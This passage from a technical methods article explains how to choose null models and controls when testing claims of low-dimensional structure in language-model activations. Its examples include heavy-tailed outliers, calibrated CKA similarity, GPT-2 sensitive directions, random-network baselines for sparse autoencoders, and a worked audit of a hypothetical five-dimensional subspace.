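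They then used the corrected exponents to decide how many weights to prune from each layer of a language model. When 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights were removed with the SparseGPT method, perplexity was 79.4 with the corrected exponents and 96.0 with the uncorrected ones, an improvement of 17.3%. The size of the gain depends on the settings, and perplexity ranged from 79.4 to 99.2 across 16 combinations of submatrix size and number. With 70% of the weights removed, perplexity improved only from 18.7 to 18.5, which is less than the variation between runs.

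Some results for LLaMA-3.1-8B got worse with FARMS, although the abstract describes the gains as uniform. When another method, Wanda, removed 85% of the weights, FARMS raised perplexity from 3,499 to 3,766. In image classification, FARMS raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

Using submatrices also makes weak learned components harder to detect. If a component is spread evenly over a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, taking a 2,000 by 2,000 block reduces its singular value by 51% but lowers the noise edge by only 30%. The component must therefore be about 43% stronger to produce an outlier in the block than in the full matrix.

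### How heavy-tailed entries create false outliers

When the entries are independent and heavy-tailed, the spectrum depends on their tail index. If the index is above 4, the largest eigenvalue still converges to the bulk edge. Between 2 and 4, the variance is finite and the bulk still follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, but the largest eigenvalues lie above the bulk edge. Below 2, the variance is infinite and the bulk itself becomes heavy-tailed. Martin and Mahoney list a power law as the limiting spectrum for indices between 2 and 4 as well, but for independent entries the fraction of eigenvalues outside the bulk tends to zero as the matrix grows.

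That small fraction is enough to break a test based on the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the entries of a 16,384 by 4,096 activation matrix follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance one. Its tail index is 3, and the probability that an entry exceeds u in size is about $0.42/u^3$ when u is large. Among 67 million entries, the largest is typically about 305. Its square divided by n is

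$$\frac{305^2}{16{,}384}\approx 5.7,$$

while the bulk edge is 2.25. The noise in the same row and column raises the actual eigenvalue to about 7.

There are other false outliers too. A single entry $x$ acts like a rank-one signal with singular value $|x|/\sqrt{n}$, and it produces an outlier when that value exceeds $\gamma^{1/4}$. Here, any entry larger than about 90 in absolute value does this, and there are typically about 38 such entries. With 100 times as many samples, the edge falls to 1.10 and the number of false outliers rises to about 120.

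Shuffling each column, as in parallel analysis, gives a valid null model here because the shuffled data contain the same extreme entries. But the test loses power. A real direction with variance 4 produces an outlier at 4.33, which the test would miss because the largest false outlier is at about 7.

### Extreme activations in language models

In many large language models, a few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Suppose we sample 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, and the activations are independent noise of variance one, except that one coordinate equals 2,000 at the first token of each text. These 16 entries out of 67 million make a single component account for 49% of the total variance. The participation ratio falls from about 3,277 to 4.2.

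Unlike the Student-t outliers, this component would reappear in new texts, because the same coordinate is extreme every time. It would therefore pass a split-half test even if the data were split by text. It is a real direction in the population, but it only separates first tokens from the rest, so it doesn't show that ordinary tokens vary in few dimensions.

How researchers handle such tokens can therefore determine the result. Wang and colleagues exclude vectors of unusual length, which would remove all 16 tokens. Jha and Reagen kept every token, and a few extreme ones might explain why their participation ratios changed so irregularly with the number of tokens.

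### Finding localised outliers

To see what caused an outlier, a researcher can check how many coordinates and tokens contribute to it. For an eigenvector v of length one, a convenient measure is the participation ratio of its squared entries,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4},$$

of which Martin and Mahoney use the fourth root. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions gives about 1,365, while the largest false outlier in the Student-t example gives about 1.1. The same formula applies to tokens if we project each centred activation onto v and scale the list of projections to length one.

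| Source of the outlier | Coordinates involved | Tokens involved |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme entry | One | One |
| One token with large values everywhere | Many | One |
| One coordinate, extreme at first tokens | One | Few |
| One coordinate with high variance throughout | One | Many |
| A direction shared by many units and tokens | Many | Many |

The count of tokens is more reliable than the count of coordinates, which depends on the basis. Rotating the activations would spread a single coordinate over many but wouldn't change the count of tokens.

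Researchers can also delete the tokens that contribute most and repeat the analysis. Deleting the 16 first tokens in the example brings the participation ratio back to about 3,276, while a direction shared by thousands of tokens would barely change. Deleting extreme tokens always weakens the top component, even in pure noise, so researchers should delete tokens from the null data by the same rule. After the deletion, the claim no longer covers every token the model processes.

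### Remedies and their costs

Clipping caps the size of every entry. In the Student-t example, clipping at 10 standard deviations removes the false outliers, because a single entry can then add at most 0.006 to an eigenvalue. But it also lowers the noise variance by about 8%, which moves the edge to 2.06, so the researcher has to re-estimate the variance. Clipping also discards the true size of extreme activations, and it changes a vector's direction by shrinking some coordinates more than others.

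Dividing each centred activation vector by its length gives a simple robust covariance, in which every token has equal weight. This removes the excess spread caused by unequal vector lengths, but also any information in the lengths. It only partly solves the problem of extreme coordinates, because the 16 first tokens would still point almost exactly along one coordinate and produce an outlier at about 5.3. Tyler's estimator, a more elaborate robust covariance, also adjusts the weights to the shape of the data, but it needs more samples than dimensions.

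A rank transform replaces the values in each column with their ranks and converts the ranks to Gaussian values. If the coordinates and tokens are independent, the ordinary bulk edge then applies whatever the original distribution was. The transform gives every coordinate the same variance, so the result no longer measures shares of variance in the original layer. It also nearly erases structure that appears only in rare, extreme values.

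Keeping only the sign of each centred entry goes further by discarding all information about size. For Gaussian activations with a weak signal spread over many coordinates, this reduces every correlation to about 64% of its original value. With 16,384 samples, a direction then needs an excess variance of about 0.79 instead of 0.5 to produce an outlier. Detecting the same direction therefore takes about 2.5 times as many samples.

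## Which null model fits which claim?

A null model should keep everything that could produce the result without the claimed structure, and destroy only that structure. The right choice therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spectrum is not flat | Independent entries of equal variance | n, d and the total variance | Everything else |
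| Coordinates vary together | Each coordinate shuffled separately | The values of each coordinate | Links between coordinates, and between tokens |
| Coordinates vary together more than slow drift along the text explains | Surrogates that keep autocorrelation | The values and autocorrelation of each coordinate | Links between coordinates |
| There is structure beyond the covariance, such as clusters | Gaussian data with matched covariance | Means, variances and correlations of the coordinates | Clusters, sparsity and heavy tails |
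| Training produced the structure | Untrained network on the same inputs | Architecture and texts | Learned weights |
| The structure depends on word order | Trained network on shuffled text | Weights, and the words in each text | Grammar, and meaning that depends on order |
| A direction separates two classes | Permuted labels | All the activations | The link between activations and labels |

Each null model combines several assumptions, and a rejection shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The coordinates of any trained layer have unequal variances, so with enough data a test will reject a null model of independent entries with equal variance, whether or not a few directions dominate. Rejecting a null model that matches the measured variances and autocorrelation is stronger evidence of low-rank structure, because those two properties can't explain the rejection.

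### Null models that keep the covariance

A null model can also preserve too much of the data's structure. Suppose a researcher has 16,384 vectors of pure noise in a layer of width 4,096, with a sample participation ratio of about 3,277. The researcher computes their sample covariance and draws 16,384 surrogate vectors from a Gaussian with that covariance. Sampling spreads the eigenvalues a second time, so the average squared eigenvalue rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and the participation ratio falls to about 2,731, making the surrogates look lower-dimensional than the original noise. If the original data had five dominant directions, the surrogates would have the same five. This comparison can't test a claim about the covariance spectrum, because the null model is built from the data's own spectrum.

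Neuroscientists have a more selective version. Their recordings often form a table with three axes: time, neuron and experimental condition. In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham introduced surrogates for testing whether a pattern in such a table is just a by-product of simpler correlations along each axis. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* describes the method, called tensor maximum entropy. The researcher computes a separate covariance for each axis; the time covariance, for example, compares every pair of time points, summing over all neurons and conditions. The researcher then chooses which covariances to keep and draws surrogates from the least structured distribution that matches the data's means and, on average, the chosen covariances.

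For activations, the axes could be token position, coordinate and document. To test a PCA result, a researcher would keep the covariances for position and document but not for coordinate. To test a claim about how the axes interact, such as that activations rotate over time, the researcher would keep all three.

Failing to reject a well-matched surrogate doesn't prove that the structure is absent. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared rotations in neural activity with 1,000 such surrogates. Rotations that were significant in the full population stopped being significant when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle and movement signals, because the test had lost power.

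### Similarity between vision and language models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence is that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the language model's ability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) checks whether the similarity expected by chance rises too.

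One common score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y are two models' centred activations on the same n inputs, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. To find its chance level, shuffle the rows of Y so that each image is paired with a random text. The average score over all possible shuffles works out at exactly

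$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where the participation ratios are the naive ones, from the sample eigenvalues. With 1,024 inputs and two layers of width 4,096 containing only noise, each participation ratio is about 819, so two completely unrelated representations score about 0.80. Narrower layers score less. A larger model can therefore appear more similar to everything just because it is wider.

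Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A deeper model has more layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. For each combination, they shuffled the pairing, applied the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recomputed every layer comparison and took the maximum, just as in the real analysis. Repeating this hundreds of times gave a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. They then replaced each raw score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s was below τ.

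They also tested a local measure, mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the ten most similar inputs in each representation and calculates what fraction of them the two lists share. Its chance level in a single layer comparison is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the width. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
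|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an analytical bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, the evidence still supported the claim that better language models share more of their neighbourhoods with vision models, but most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is noticeable, so the paper goes too far when it says at one point that the calibrated scores show no systematic increase. The models also didn't agree on exact distances between close neighbours. Scores from a version of CKA that responds only to very close points were indistinguishable from chance for most combinations.

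All 204 combinations were still significantly more similar than chance, on both the global and local measures. P-values alone would therefore not have distinguished the claim that survived from the one that mostly didn't.

The shuffle assumes that the image–text pairs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several images from one article, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping.

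### Random directions in GPT-2

The other case concerns how a network responds when a researcher pushes its activations in some direction. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, added vectors of increasing length to GPT-2 small's activations and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, changed these probabilities much less than directions drawn using the mean and covariance of real activations.

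Covariance-matched and isotropic random directions are very different in a layer with an uneven spectrum. In GPT-2 small, each activation vector has 768 coordinates. If ten principal components hold half of the variance, a covariance-matched direction has about half of its squared length in those ten, while an isotropic direction has about 1.3%. An experiment that compares a supposed feature with isotropic directions may therefore detect only that the feature lies where activations vary most.

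Heimersheim and Mendel used the covariance-matched baseline and still found that pushing an activation towards another real activation had more effect than pushing it towards a random one. They took this as evidence that the network responds especially strongly to real features. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from activation x to a target y is y − x, so moving along it also removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, either both real or both random with matched covariance. With about 2 million tokens, the difference between real and random directions almost vanished. Heimersheim has since noted on the original post that he is less confident in the result.

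The better baseline also weakened a finding about sparse autoencoders. Gurnee had reported that replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than adding an isotropic error of the same length, and called the reconstruction errors pathological. In the middle of the network, these errors changed predictions about as much as covariance-matched errors did, though the agreement varied between layers.

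Matching the covariance is right here because the claim is about the effect on predictions, which the covariance doesn't determine. The covariance also doesn't fully explain GPT-2's activations. Real activations sit on a kind of plateau, where small changes have little effect on the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations that also matched statistical and geometric properties of autoencoder features, but these still lacked the plateaus.

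### Randomising the network or the analysis

There are several ways to randomize an untrained network's weights, and each gives a different null model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared three of them using the Pythia language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The first used the weights from before training. The second replaced every trained matrix with Gaussian random numbers of the same mean and variance, which keeps the scale of each layer. The third did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input.

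They trained sparse autoencoders on each version and scored how well a language model could explain the resulting features. In the larger models, random networks often scored about as well as trained ones. The versions that kept the trained scale were generally closer to the trained network than the initial checkpoint was, so a difference from that checkpoint may partly reflect the size of the weights. But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

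Researchers can also randomise part of the analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network but fixed some of the autoencoder's weights at random values, or let them move only slightly from those values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

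Some measures do separate trained from random networks. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how strongly each output feature of a layer responds to small changes in each input feature. These responses were concentrated in substantially fewer pairs of features in trained networks than in networks with random weights.

### An audit of a five-dimensional subspace

Suppose a paper reports that a layer of width 4,096 represents news articles in a five-dimensional subspace. The evidence comes from every token of 40 articles, each 500 tokens long. After centring, the first five principal components hold 12% of the variance. The table compares this with several null models. The noise values are calculated, and the other three rows are invented for the example:

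| Data | Variance in five components, same articles | Same components, new articles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Noise with correlated tokens | 4.4% | 0.12% |
| Surrogates that break links between coordinates | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Untrained network | 9% | 4% |
| Trained network | 12% | 7% |

If we treat the 20,000 tokens as independent, γ is 0.205 and the bulk edge is about 2.1 times the average variance. The five eigenvalues average about 98, so they look highly significant.

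But the tokens come from only 40 articles. If all the tokens in an article had the same activation, there would be 40 samples and γ would be 102.4. Noise would then give at most 39 nonzero eigenvalues after centring, in a band from about 83 to 124. The first five components would hold about 15% of the variance, so the reported 12% would be unremarkable in this extreme case.

Real tokens lie between these extremes, so the next step is to measure the autocorrelation. Suppose it levels off at 0.3 for distant tokens in the same article. Noise with this plateau has 39 outliers between about 26 and 38, and the first five hold 4.4% of the variance. The reported 12% is well above 4.4%, even though this null model is slightly too strict because real topic directions also raise the plateau.

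To test whether the subspace extends beyond these articles, the researcher divides them into five groups of eight, fits the components on four groups and measures how much of the fifth group's variance they capture. Directions that arose by chance would capture 5/4,096, or 0.12%. The fitted components capture 7% on average, which shows that much of the subspace is real in the population but that the original figure of 12% was too high.

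The held-out variances also help check whether five is the right number of components. Suppose the first seven components hold 2.3%, 1.6%, 1.2%, 1.0%, 0.9%, 0.8% and 0.7% of the variance in new articles. There is no sharp drop after the fifth, so the cutoff at five is the researcher's choice. The other 93% of the variance lies outside the five-component subspace, so the articles' activations are not confined to it.

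Next, the researcher builds surrogates by swapping whole 500-token blocks between articles, separately for each coordinate. Tokens keep their positions, so an extreme activation at the start of every article would remain in the surrogates. Across 199 surrogates, the five components never explain more than 1.5% of the variance in new articles, so the p-value is 1/200. The coordinates therefore vary together for reasons beyond position and slow drift. If the researcher picked this layer because it gave the best result out of 32, they have to repeat that choice for each surrogate, using the same swaps in every layer.

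The researcher runs the untrained network on the same articles with the same splits. Its five components hold 4% of the variance in new articles, so training accounts for at most part of the 7%. Because a single untrained network is one random draw, the researcher should repeat this step with several seeds and with weights that match the scale of the trained weights. The trained and untrained subspaces may also be unrelated, even though they hold similar shares of variance. The researcher can check this by projecting the trained activations onto the untrained subspace.

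If the paper also claims that the subspace encodes, say, whether an article is about politics, the researcher would permute the labels across whole articles. Permuting them token by token would treat a 500-token article as 500 independent examples.

### Testing whether the network uses the subspace

So far the audit shows only how activations vary. To test whether the network relies on the five directions, the researcher runs it on new articles, replaces each activation's components along those directions with their averages, and records how much the prediction loss rises. Using averages instead of zeros keeps the activations closer to their normal range.

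The rise in loss is hard to interpret without a control. Suppose averaging out the subspace raises the loss by 0.10. Averaging out five random isotropic directions might raise it by only 0.002, because they hold just 0.12% of the variance. The subspace would then seem fifty times as important as random directions. A fairer control averages out other principal components that together hold 7% of the variance, as the subspace does. If this raises the loss by 0.09 to 0.13, the network depends on the five directions no more than on others with as much variance. This control also avoids the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim found, because both interventions remove part of the original activation.

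A causal test needs further controls if the researcher chose the subspace for its causal effect. Distributed alignment search chooses subspaces this way, optimising each one until changing the activations within it has the desired effect on the output. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, cite earlier findings that the method can succeed even in untrained models, which have no learned mechanism to find. Researchers should therefore run the whole search on the untrained network, because only testing the trained network's subspace in it would make the comparison too easy.

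Rozner and Shain propose fine-tuning a model on one altered example and measuring which other examples change with it, a method that doesn't search for a subspace. In one test, they used it to distinguish the "-er" in "teacher" from the "-er" in "taller". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, a trained RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 and an untrained one 0.52. This shows that the trained model treats the two uses differently, but not where in its activations the difference lies.

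After the audit, the paper could report that five directions hold about 7% of the variance in new articles, compared with 4% before training, and that the network does not depend on them unusually strongly. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the network has a five-dimensional representation of news.

### What a paper should report

Readers can repeat most of this audit if the paper gives:

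- the number of documents, the tokens taken from each, and any tokens excluded
- the centring, scaling and choice of coordinates, and the exact formula for any dimension
- the autocorrelation within documents, and the effective sample size for the statistic in question
- what the null model keeps and destroys, and the range of values it produced as well as the p-value
- the result on documents that played no part in finding the subspace
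- how the untrained network's weights were set, and its result on the same texts
- every layer, site and number of components that the researchers tried
- for an intervention, how much variance it removed and what a control of equal size did
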